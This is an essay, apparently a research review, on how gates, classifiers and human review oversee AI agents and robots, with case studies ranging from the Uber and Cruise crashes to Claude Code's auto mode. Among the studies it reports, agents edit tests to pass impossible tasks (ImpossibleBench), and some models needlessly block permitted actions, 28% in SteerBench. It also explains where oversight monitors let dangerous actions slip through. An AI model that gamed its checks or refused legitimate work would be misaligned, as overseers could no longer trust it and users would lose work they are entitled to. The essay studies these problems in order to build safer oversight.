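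These scores also depend on how common misfit cases are. Misfit cases made up 23% of the questions in this test, but they might be 1% of a gate's traffic. If a "none" score of 0.50 is correct in the test, the same evidence implies a probability of only about 3% at the lower rate. Antunes and colleagues correct for this by shifting the score to match the rate in use, but the operator has to know that rate, and usually doesn't when a category is missing. Even 3% may be enough to justify asking a question, since the gate above should never allow an action once *u* reaches 2%.

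In an early trial on real legal documents, the model learned 28 document types and saw no others during training. In a sample of 60,000 documents from outside those types, 58% later scored below the adequacy threshold. That is encouraging for a score that needs no examples of misfit cases, but 42% still scored above the threshold. Another model had decided which documents counted as outside, so some may have been misclassified.

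A caller who can't train the model can ask a yes/no question about each label, in addition to the choice question. Such questions let Jev reject wrong sums in the arithmetic test by Zhong and colleagues.

The questions should also be worded so that "no" can be the correct answer to both. If a gate checks whether an action is safe and then whether it is unsafe, one answer should always be "yes", so the answers can't identify a case that fits neither label. Better questions would be "May this run exactly as proposed?" and "Should the agent give up this goal?" If the agent proposes deleting the only copy of some old logs, the correct answer to both is "no", which the code can treat as a reason to ask a person.

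Open-set recognition is the study of classifiers that may meet classes absent from their training. A common approach turns each case into a list of numbers, f(x), so that similar cases lie close together. The software then measures the distance from a new case to the nearest known example:

d(x) = the smallest value of ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖ over all known examples xᵢ.

Distance methods reject a case as unfamiliar if its distance from the known data is above a threshold. Density methods instead estimate how common similar cases were in the known data and reject the case if they were rare. Neither method needs examples of the missing category.

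Both methods measure how unusual a case is, which is different from whether any label fits it. A request in an unusual language may be far from every known example and still be plainly safe. Conversely, the deletion of the uncopied logs may have nearly the same command, user request and folder as a hundred harmless deletions, and differ only in that no backup exists. A distance score would detect that case only if f(x) gave a lot of weight to whether a backup exists. With decision models, a caller can also write a new list of labels for every request, and so may have no examples to measure distances from.

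### Conformal prediction and the empty set

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. The operator starts with labelled cases that were not used in training. For each case, the software computes a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label, so a high score means a poor fit. It sorts the scores to choose a cut-off. With 99 cases and a target of 95%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. For a new case, the set contains every label whose score is at or below the cut-off.

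Suppose the cut-off is 0.55, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.45. If a gate returns 0.99 for "allow" and 0.01 for "block", the set contains only "allow". If it returns 0.52 and 0.48, the set contains both labels, and the gate should ask a person. With a more accurate model and a cut-off of 0.30, a label needs at least 0.70, so 0.52 and 0.48 produce an empty set.

An empty set here indicates a close call rather than a case that no label fits. The two probabilities add up to one, so the set is empty only when both are moderate. A case that fits neither label can still get 0.99 for "allow", and its set will then contain "allow". An empty set is better evidence of a missing category if the scores come from separate yes/no questions, because all of them can be low at once.

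The method guarantees that at least 95% of the sets will contain the correct label, on average over calibration samples and new cases. This holds even for a poorly calibrated model, but only if the new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones. In practice, that means they come from the same source and in the same mix, so a new kind of case breaks the assumption.

The guarantee can also hold while the system fails on every misfit case. No set of listed labels can contain the right answer to such a case, but if misfit cases are 1% of the traffic, they fit within the 5% of sets that are allowed to be wrong. In *CATWAY*, a paper on robots discussed below, Derner (2026) also objects that the guarantee covers sets of labels and ignores the consequences of the resulting actions. It therefore counts a wrong "allow" the same as a wrong "block".

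### Trading coverage for accuracy

Some operators can't quantify the harm of a mistake but can state what error rate they will tolerate. In selective classification, the system decides only the cases it is most confident about. Coverage is the share of cases it decides, and selective risk is the error rate among those decisions. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at each level of coverage, so an operator can find the largest share of cases the system can decide without exceeding a given error rate.

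The curve measures risk only for the kinds of cases in the test set. Suppose every test case fits a label, and the gate decides 80% of them and gets 2% of those decisions wrong. It then receives 1,000 new cases, of which 30 fit no label, and it confidently answers 18 of those 30, all wrongly. If it handles the other 970 as it did in the test, it makes about 34 mistakes in 794 decisions, a risk of 4.2% instead of the measured 2%.

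Choosing a threshold from the curve also takes care. If an operator wants 95% accuracy and picks the lowest threshold that reached it in a sample, that threshold will often have done so partly by luck. Brom repeatedly chose thresholds this way for Jev and Laya, and found that they missed the target too often in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method called Learn then Test, which accepts a threshold only if its result would be unlikely by chance, avoided this in all 190.

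That protection requires labelled cases. For a related rule, Brom calculates that a threshold must accept at least 58 cases, all of them correct, before it can support a 95% target, and at least 298 for a 99% target. The protection also depends on new cases resembling the labelled ones. When Brom set a threshold for Jev on requests in English, the threshold met a 95% target in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

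Brom also proves that no threshold can raise accuracy above what the best possible decision-maker could reach from the same input, because a threshold only selects which cases to decide. Adding relevant information or asking a broader question can raise this limit. For a case that fits no label on the existing list, the limit is zero.

### Deferring to a better judge

Chow's rule treats a question to a person as having a fixed cost. Learning to defer also considers whether the person, or the larger model, would do better on this particular case. If the system has a 60% chance of being right and the expert 55%, passing the case on makes matters worse, however unsure the system is. If every error costs the same, the system should defer when

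P(expert is right) − P(system is right) > (cost of deferring / cost of an error).

In full versions of the method, developers train the system and the deferral rule together, on cases that include the expert's answers. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler procedure for a small and a large model. They calibrate both, group past cases by the small model's confidence, and estimate the large model's advantage in each group. A new case goes to the large model only if the advantage in its group is big enough.

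In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), Jev compared answers from other AI systems and passed its low-confidence cases to GPT-6. On the cases Jev kept, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 94.7% and 94.4%. On the cases it passed on, GPT-6 was right 75.0% of the time and Jev 67.7%. Using GPT-6 for the cases Jev kept would therefore have added cost but almost no accuracy.

A threshold in the code triggered the handover. Yang and colleagues gave models an explicit option to hand a question to a stronger model, but found that a confidence threshold usually worked better. For all but one of the models they compared, using a threshold to hand over the same number of questions left the model more accurate on the rest.

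Deferring a case to another judge doesn't help with a missing category if that judge has the same list. The accuracy figures used to set the deferral rule don't show this problem, because they come from cases with a listed answer. A person or model that receives cases that fit no label needs to be able to give an answer outside the list, such as "order a copy first".

### A robot gate built on costs

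Derner combines several of these ideas in CATWAY, a gate that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Instead of rating an instruction as safe or unsafe, the gate estimates the probabilities of four conditions. "Put a bolt in tray 1" is ambiguous if the workshop stocks three types of bolt. An instruction is infeasible if the robot lacks a necessary tool or object, and unsafe if it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority. Otherwise it is clear. The operator sets a cost for each combination of action and condition:

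| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The gate picks the action with the lowest expected cost, as in Chow's rule. With these costs, it executes an instruction only if

P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe).

If the only alternative to "clear" is "unsafe", a probability of just over 5% for "unsafe" is enough to make the robot ask. When an operator changes the error costs, the same calculation gives the new thresholds without retraining.

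Asking has a cost even when the instruction is unsafe, because the person may insist and the robot may then obey. More generally, Derner shows that a question is worthwhile only if its cost plus the expected cost of mistakes after the reply is lower than the cost of acting at once. The fixed cost of 2 in the example above therefore has to account for the chance that the reviewer answers wrongly.

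Derner tested the gate with three small language models, each with and without a short reasoning step. The gate prompts the model to classify an instruction ten times and rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, then combines the answers using 432 labelled household instructions. On other household instructions, the average cost was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the same models with a direct prompt, a prompt that included the costs, or no gate. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests.

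The advantage shrank in new settings. Without refitting, the gate had significantly lower costs in only 9 of 18 comparisons for a factory robot and a delivery robot, and in 10 of 18 on a navigation test by other researchers. Its costs were never significantly higher. The tests covered decisions about written instructions, with no physical robot. Zero unsafe executions out of 142 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, which is high if each one can injure someone. Derner defined the candidate designs and the rule for choosing among them after seeing test results, which may favour the chosen design somewhat.

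A cost rule can fail when the probability it uses is too coarse. In the study, if a gate used only the ten classifications, the highest possible score was a unanimous vote for "clear". For two of the six model set-ups, calibration left so much probability for the other three conditions that even a unanimous vote fell below the threshold, so the gate never executed a clear instruction. Adding the ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk fixed this, because they still vary when the votes are unanimous.

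CATWAY includes the labels "ambiguous" and "infeasible", so it covers many cases that would not fit a gate with only "safe" and "unsafe". Its four probabilities still add up to one, which leaves no room for a case that fits none of the labels. A software agent with this kind of gate would probably delete the only copy of the old logs without asking. The gate would rate the request as clear because it has one reading, the agent can carry it out, and no written rule forbids it.

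## What happens after the label: actions tied to the wrong category

A label in a gate like CATWAY can cause harm only when other software acts on it. Usually a programmer has attached one fixed response to each label, such as running a command, ending a task or calling a person, and chose that response with ordinary cases in mind. A case that fits none of the labels still gets the response attached to the label it was given, and the harm depends on how badly that response suits the case.

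In the case of the uncopied logs, for instance, the label "block" can still lead to a copy if the program sends the agent back to plan again, but not if the program ends the task. A tester who looks only at the labels would score both programs the same.

Two accidents with self-driving cars show how much can depend on the response. Both also had causes that have little to do with labels.

### Tempe, 2018

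On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It used the label to predict what the object would do next. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally get the goal of travelling along that lane. The software combined this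 goal with the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) to predict a path. "Other" objects had no goal. The software predicted that they would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. The new prediction therefore started from a single position, which can't show which way something is moving. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the changes:

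| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
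| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Throughout, the woman was crossing from the car's left towards its lane. In every row before the last two, the software predicted that she would either stand still or move parallel to the car. Neither would put her in the car's path, so the software made no plan to avoid her. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later she was fully in the way and there was no longer room.

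The software then applied a second fixed response. Uber had limited its braking to about 0.7 g, although the police estimated that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. If avoiding a collision required more than the software's limits allowed, the software held back its braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms that would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact, braking within the limits could not prevent the collision. Uber had programmed the car to sound an alert and slow down gradually in that situation, without braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

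The NTSB states that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, so a category was missing from the list of expected movements. The list of objects did include the correct label for the woman, "pedestrian", but the software assigned pedestrians a goal only near crosswalks. If it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian, it might still have predicted her path from her speed. The accident therefore involved wrong labels as well as a missing category, and the rule for discarding the tracking history made both more dangerous.

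The software also had a residual label, "other", and used it several times. The label was correct, since the software couldn't identify the object, but it was of little use because the response attached to it was suited to a harmless object at the roadside.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, removed the one-second delay, and allowed hard braking even when it could not prevent a collision. The NTSB lists no new label among the technical changes. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through the updated software and reported that the software would have recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Because the update combined several changes, the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history contributed.

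The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Further factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The labels explain why the car did not react, but several other safeguards also had to fail for the crash to happen.

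### San Francisco, 2023

The second accident involved a driverless robotaxi. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's software chose what to do after a collision based on the kind of collision it detected. In a recall notice the following month, Cruise explained that the software had mistaken this one for a side impact, so the car tried to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over makes sense after a minor knock from another car, because a stationary car blocks traffic and may be hit again, but it can seriously injure or kill someone who is under the car.

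The software could already respond by staying put, so its main error was choosing wrongly from the list, and it isn't clear that any category was missing. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the accident for Cruise, found that the car had also lost track of the person. The software briefly detected her legs in a camera's view but neither classified nor tracked them. A new label such as "person under the car" would not have helped unless the software could detect when it applied. A rule to stay still after any collision until someone had checked would have worked without the right label, but it would also have led to more blocked roads.

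### Two labels, several meanings

The designers of software gates make the same kind of choice when they decide what a rejection does. In *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the planner is a general model that controls a robot arm, and three gates can output only "allow" or "reject". The task gate checks the user's instruction, and a rejection ends the task. The action gate checks each step the planner proposes. The commit gate checks two operations that may be impossible to undo, opening the gripper and pouring, just before they happen. A rejection by the action gate or the commit gate returns control to the planner, which can propose something else.

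In one simulated task, the user asks the robot to put a cup of water on a coaster, with a laptop in between. When the planner proposes to carry the cup over the laptop, the action gate rejects the route and the planner goes around it. The gate's list has no label for the right answer, "yes, but by another route", but the system can still reach it because the planner writes its own plans and "reject" applies to only one of them.

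Zhu and colleagues did not let the action and commit gates end a task, because the decision models behind them make mistakes. If one of these gates wrongly rejects a safe step, the planner can propose another, so the mistake does little harm. This is useful when a case fits neither label.

The tests included 21 simulated tasks like the one with the cup, in which the goal is acceptable but the obvious way of reaching it is not. GPT-6 Astra attempted each task three times, and the researchers tried three models as gates:

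| Set-up | Harmful | Safe and completed | Safe but not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gates and no safety policy | 31.7% | 57.1% | 11.1% |
| Gates using Jev | 0% | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| Gates using OpenAI's Decisions API | 0% | 71.4% | 28.6% |
| Gates using GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 87.3% | 12.7% |

("Harmful" includes runs that would probably have caused damage, such as carrying milk over a power strip.)

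Most of the runs that would have been harmful became unfinished tasks with Jev, but nearly all of them became completed tasks with GPT-6 Luna as the gate. Both used the same two labels, so having only two labels did not prevent completion. GPT-6 Luna was slower, taking about 12 seconds per review, compared with 1.5 to 2 seconds for the decision models.

The table can't show how much of the safety came from the gates, because the planner also received a written safety policy. One rule in that policy forbids carrying open liquids over objects that must stay dry, which nearly states the answer to the cup task. The researchers also could not measure wrongful rejections by the action and commit gates, because a rejected step never runs.

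*Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, which also has two answers, "pass" and "flag". It checks calls that change a company's records, such as cancelling a booking. Before use, a language model turns the company's policy into yes/no questions and short programs. Kev, an open decision model similar to Jev, answers the questions, and the programs check dates, amounts and other recorded facts. If JevAct flags a call, it returns the problems it found, and the agent can correct the call, ask the user for information or explain why the request is impossible. After two flags, the next call the agent proposes runs unchecked. A flag therefore gives the agent a chance to reconsider, but an agent that keeps trying can still change or delete a record.

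In a single trial of 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 50% without the gate and 72% with it. To test whether the extra chance to revise was enough to produce this gain, the researchers also flagged every such call once, right or wrong, and GPT-4.1 again solved 50%. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, flagging every such call helped as much as the gate's real flags. Both raised the share of tasks solved in all three attempts from 32% to 42%. A gate's good results may therefore depend little on which label it chooses, and an operator can find out only by running a comparison like this.

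The study also measured how much its list of questions leaves out. Of 260 labelled calls from development, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those failed none of the questions. *Think Before You Act* explains that the questions cover the company's policy but not what the user asked for, so a call can follow every rule and still be wrong. A gate of this kind passes any call with none of the listed problems, so a call whose only problem is unlisted still runs.

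### Giving the agent another option

Besides a checker's labels, the options open to the agent itself also affect what it does. OpenAI's earlier models mostly learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. This works badly for questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as possible while keeping the answer itself safe. The model may answer in full, give only general guidance, or refuse and suggest something safer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful on such questions than the older o3, and that GPT-5's remaining unsafe answers were less serious.

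Adding the label "partly allow" to a gate isn't enough to reproduce this approach. GPT-5 writes the partial answer itself, but the gate's label would need code to select which part of a command to run.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tested the effect of giving AI agents an explicit option to stop and flag a problem for a person. It changes the tests in programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent can then pass only by violating the instructions, for example by editing the tests or writing code that treats them as special cases, so every pass counts as cheating. Such a task is a misfit case for an agent that is expected to finish, because there is no right way to finish it. With the option to stop, OpenAI's models cheated far less often, but the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was smaller.

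Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, studied the options in more detail. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent is about to take an action, such as uploading a file. The two versions of each pair differ in one fact, for instance whether a policy permits the upload. A model that takes the fact into account should act in the safe version and stop in the unsafe one. Sensitivity is the difference between the two:

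sensitivity = P(acts | safe version) − P(acts | unsafe version).

A model that ignores the fact scores 0, and one that always responds correctly scores 100 percentage points.

Some models took unsafe actions that they had blocked when asked for a verdict. When Chen and colleagues asked GLM-4.7-Flash to answer "allow" or "block", it blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions. When they asked it to continue the task, it took the unsafe action 98.3% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked 53.3% and took 89.2%. An operator therefore can't infer how a model will behave as an agent from its verdicts.

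A further experiment varied two features of the request. A checkpoint prompt presented the choice as a single decision and explained that no tool would run and no further turn would follow. An ordinary prompt let the agent carry on with its work. Under each prompt, the model could either choose only between the proposed action and stopping, or also take a different action. The table gives the sensitivity in percentage points:

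| Model | Checkpoint, act or stop | Checkpoint, open choice | Ordinary turn, act or stop | Ordinary turn, open choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 |

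The checkpoint prompt raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points when averaged over the two sets of options. At a checkpoint, all six were more sensitive when they could only act or stop. But in an ordinary turn, only two were more sensitive with those options, and the other four were more sensitive with the open choice.

These results favour a separate checkpoint with two answers, at least for catching clear violations. However, in every situation one of the two answers was correct, so the experiment does not show what happens when both are wrong. It also suggests that adding an option may achieve little by itself, since with the open choice the models took a different action in only 111 of 21,600 responses (about 0.5%).

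Other models suggest alternatives much more readily. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) stopped recorded agent runs just before a risky step and had 20 models write the next thought and action. They sorted the actions into six types: carrying out the request, asking for missing information, asking for confirmation, gathering data, proposing an alternative, and refusing. The agent could fulfil the request safely in some of the 1,249 items, but in others any way of fulfilling it as stated would cause the harm. The request to delete the uncopied logs would belong to the second kind.

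When there was no safe way to do what the user asked, frontier models most often proposed an alternative, while general open-weight models more often carried out the request. Frontier models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of these items, compared with 5% to 7% of items where a safe way existed. The open-weight models acted unsafely in 58% to 83% of items with no safe way and 12% to 22% of items with one.

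The result may differ from Chen and colleagues' because they tested none of the strongest models. The prompt may also have contributed, since it presented a finished action and asked for exactly that action if it was correct. A gate designer who wants alternatives should probably not expect them from a small model given a ready-made command.

In some items, Shang and colleagues also removed a review step that could have stopped the agent's action before it took effect. Of the cases the models had handled safely in the original version, 52.3% became unsafe. Part of this may follow directly from the change, because an action that is acceptable when someone will confirm it can be reckless when it takes effect immediately. The agents needed to be more careful without the review step, and in these cases they were not careful enough.

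### Whether more options make agents stop needlessly

A reasonable objection to longer lists is that agents will misuse the new options. An agent that can ask a person may ask about everything, or hand over hard work to avoid doing it. It may also give a different answer each time it sees the same case. With only two labels, the agent at least has to decide.

Needless stopping is common. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested models in 30 configurations on 106 workplace situations. Each model had to recommend one of five actions (continue, show progress, ask for clarification, request approval or escalate) and state whether the proposed action was allowed or blocked. The models held back 28.1% of the actions that should have gone ahead and allowed 1.0% of those that should have been blocked.

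In one situation, an agent is about to send 12,400 debt notices to people on benefits, using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. All 30 configurations held the notices back. In the matching situation, the agent is about to send a single notice, and signed checks confirm that it is lawful, that the records meet the test and that due process was followed. 24 of the 30 configurations held this notice back too. They may have reacted to the resemblance between the two cases, but the scores alone can't show why they held it back.

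The exact rate of needless stopping is uncertain. In 17 situations, the test software had added a warning flag, sometimes only because the evidence contained a word such as "score". Excluding those situations lowers the rate to 19.4%, while replacing Serdar and Mertayak's own answers with the majority view of three human raters raises it to 41.1%. The models tested date from June 2026 or earlier. Still, in every version of the analysis, needless stops were far more common than unsafe approvals.

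This doesn't show that the five actions caused the stopping. The test had no version with only two actions, and its scores count only "allowed" and "blocked". A request for clarification therefore counts the same as a refusal to act, although the first may take a user ten seconds and the second may end the job. Cost-based rules like those in the previous section treat them differently, and so does Microsoft's gate, which separates "ask human" from "block". The burden of a question depends on how many others the reviewer already has.

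The robot tests show more clearly that the available options can't always explain why a model stops. Zhu and colleagues asked a physical robot to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand and to place a knife near one. Without gates, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon declined both tasks without moving the arm. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra had completed 16 of 18 cleaver runs and 14 of 18 knife runs. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models started at once. The options were the same throughout, so the models' caution probably came from their training about people.

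The models also gave inconsistent answers when only two outcomes counted. In Serdar and Mertayak's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning, the majority answer over five attempts was right in 93.4% of situations, but all five answers were right in only 79.2%. A shorter list would not remove this kind of inconsistency. But Chen and colleagues' results support part of the objection, because adding an option shifted behaviour by different amounts, and even in different directions, across models. An operator who adds "ask" or "propose something else" has to test the change on the model in use.

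Evasion is a problem in customer support, where an agent can end a difficult conversation by transferring the user to a person. In the telecom tasks used to test JevAct, giving up too early was the main failure. JevAct therefore checks handovers as well as actions. It keeps a list of troubleshooting steps for each type of problem, and when the agent tries to hand the user over, Kev estimates whether each necessary step has been tried, verified or ruled out. If a necessary step is still open, the gate returns that step to the agent once. Under the instructions for building the list, a condition nobody has discussed does not count as ruled out, so an agent can't skip the roaming settings just because the user never mentioned travelling.

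With JevAct, the share of telecom tasks solved in all three attempts rose for all eight agents, by 16.9 points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. The hand-off check is a likely reason, but *Think Before You Act* did not test it separately from the rest of the system. The gain disappeared when a different model played the user. The researchers turned off the hand-off check for the airline tasks because, in offline tests, it had flagged 26% of the hand-offs in conversations that the agent had otherwise handled correctly.

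## What human reviewers see and how much they can handle

A case that fits none of the labels often never reaches a human reviewer. If the system gives it an ordinary label, the only record is a log entry. Even when the system sends it to a reviewer, it joins a queue with every other doubtful case, and the reviewer may have only seconds to notice what is unusual about it.

### Records that look normal

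Suppose the gate lets the agent delete the only copy of the old logs. The stored record might contain the time, the command, the label "allow" and a probability of 0.99. Every field is valid, and the record looks just like one for a harmless deletion. A reviewer who searches for errors, empty fields or low probabilities will not find it.

Sending low-confidence cases to a person catches only some wrong labels. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built software that sorts an agent's tools into categories such as spending or deleting, so that a user can set one rule for each category. The software asks the user when its confidence falls below 0.6, which happened for only 3 of 120 tools. In a simulation that banned one category at a time, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category. Asking about low-confidence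 tools reduced this only to 11%. These tools each had a correct category, but a case that fits no category would also miss human review if the software labeled it with high confidence.

Counts by label can also hide a new kind of event. Suppose a gate handles 10,000 actions a day, and usually allows 9,400, blocks 300 and sends 300 to a person. The company then changes its backup software, and 40 deletions a day that used to be harmless would now destroy the only copy of a file. The gate allows 30 of them and blocks the other 10, so blocked actions rise from 300 to 310. Nobody notices, because a count that averages 300 typically varies by about 17 in either direction from day to day. Meanwhile, the company loses files 30 times a day through deletions counted among the 9,390 allowed actions. To find them, someone would have to break the counts down by something other than the label, such as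 whether a backup exists, or read a sample of individual records.

### How escalations add up

A more cautious gate would send such cases to a person, but reviewers have limited time. If the gate escalates 3% of 10,000 daily actions and each review takes 4 minutes, the work comes to

10,000 × 0.03 × 4 minutes = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours a day.

If a new situation doubles the share to 6%, reviewers need 40 hours a day. A team with 20 hours a day clears 300 of the 600 cases that arrive each day, so after five days it has a backlog of 1,500 cases, or 100 hours of work. Raising the gate's threshold for sending cases to review would shorten the queue, but more actions would run without review.

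The team could also keep up by spending two minutes on each case, and people often decide much faster than that. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Those who saw a full log of the agent's earlier steps took a median of 38.6 seconds. At that speed, 300 cases would take just over three hours, but these volunteers approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests.

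### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a queue of this kind helped block streets in San Francisco. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat dark lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed. The worker gives advice without taking control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

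Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

According to the timeline in Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, some signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

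The delays also affected emergency services. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had 70 remote staff for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide.

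The cars already had a suitable rule for a single dark traffic signal, but too little information about the power cut as a whole. Each request concerned one intersection, even though the extra requests had a common cause. A company that staffs for the average number of requests can easily fall behind when one event causes many cars to send requests at once.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a whole region as having no power, which reduces the number of requests. The alert requires Waymo to record what each request is about, because the total number of requests could rise for many reasons. The gate's reviewers could likewise record what each case is about. If 300 extra cases a day all involve deletions without a backup, one new rule to copy the files first could replace 20 hours of daily review.

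A broad label can also mislead, as it did with the official figures from that evening. California's regulator counts a "stoppage event" whenever a car stops for at least two minutes and can't proceed without outside help. Waymo reported 1,593 of them but pointed out that some resulted from heavy traffic or other drivers' behaviour, so the total isn't a count of cars waiting at dark signals. KQED and SFCTA both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. that day, so some must have stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco noted.

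### Approval fatigue

Reviewers who see too many requests may start to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability of human oversight.

Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

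Most of the commands may be safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a command does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than a preference for letting the agent decide.

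An experiment by Anthropic is more informative because the right answer was known. The researchers replaced one permission prompt in a programming session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its product. Still, the drop over the session is consistent with approval fatigue.

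That change was to make "auto mode" the default for many users. In this mode, a classifier takes over most of the approvals. Reading files and editing the project's own files need no check, but most other actions go through up to two stages. The first stage answers a single yes/no question about whether to block the action, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt. If it answers yes, a second stage reasons about the action in writing before deciding. The earlier post gives these error rates:

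| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorized dangerous actions allowed | Simulated data thefts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of test actions | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% of dangerous actions that get through amount to only about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

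When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The software stops the agent and prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user to prompt, it ends the process.

If the classifier blocks the deletion of the uncopied logs, the agent can copy them first, as with Dreadnode's gate. But the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so it might allow the deletion if the only evidence that no other copy exists is in a tool's output.

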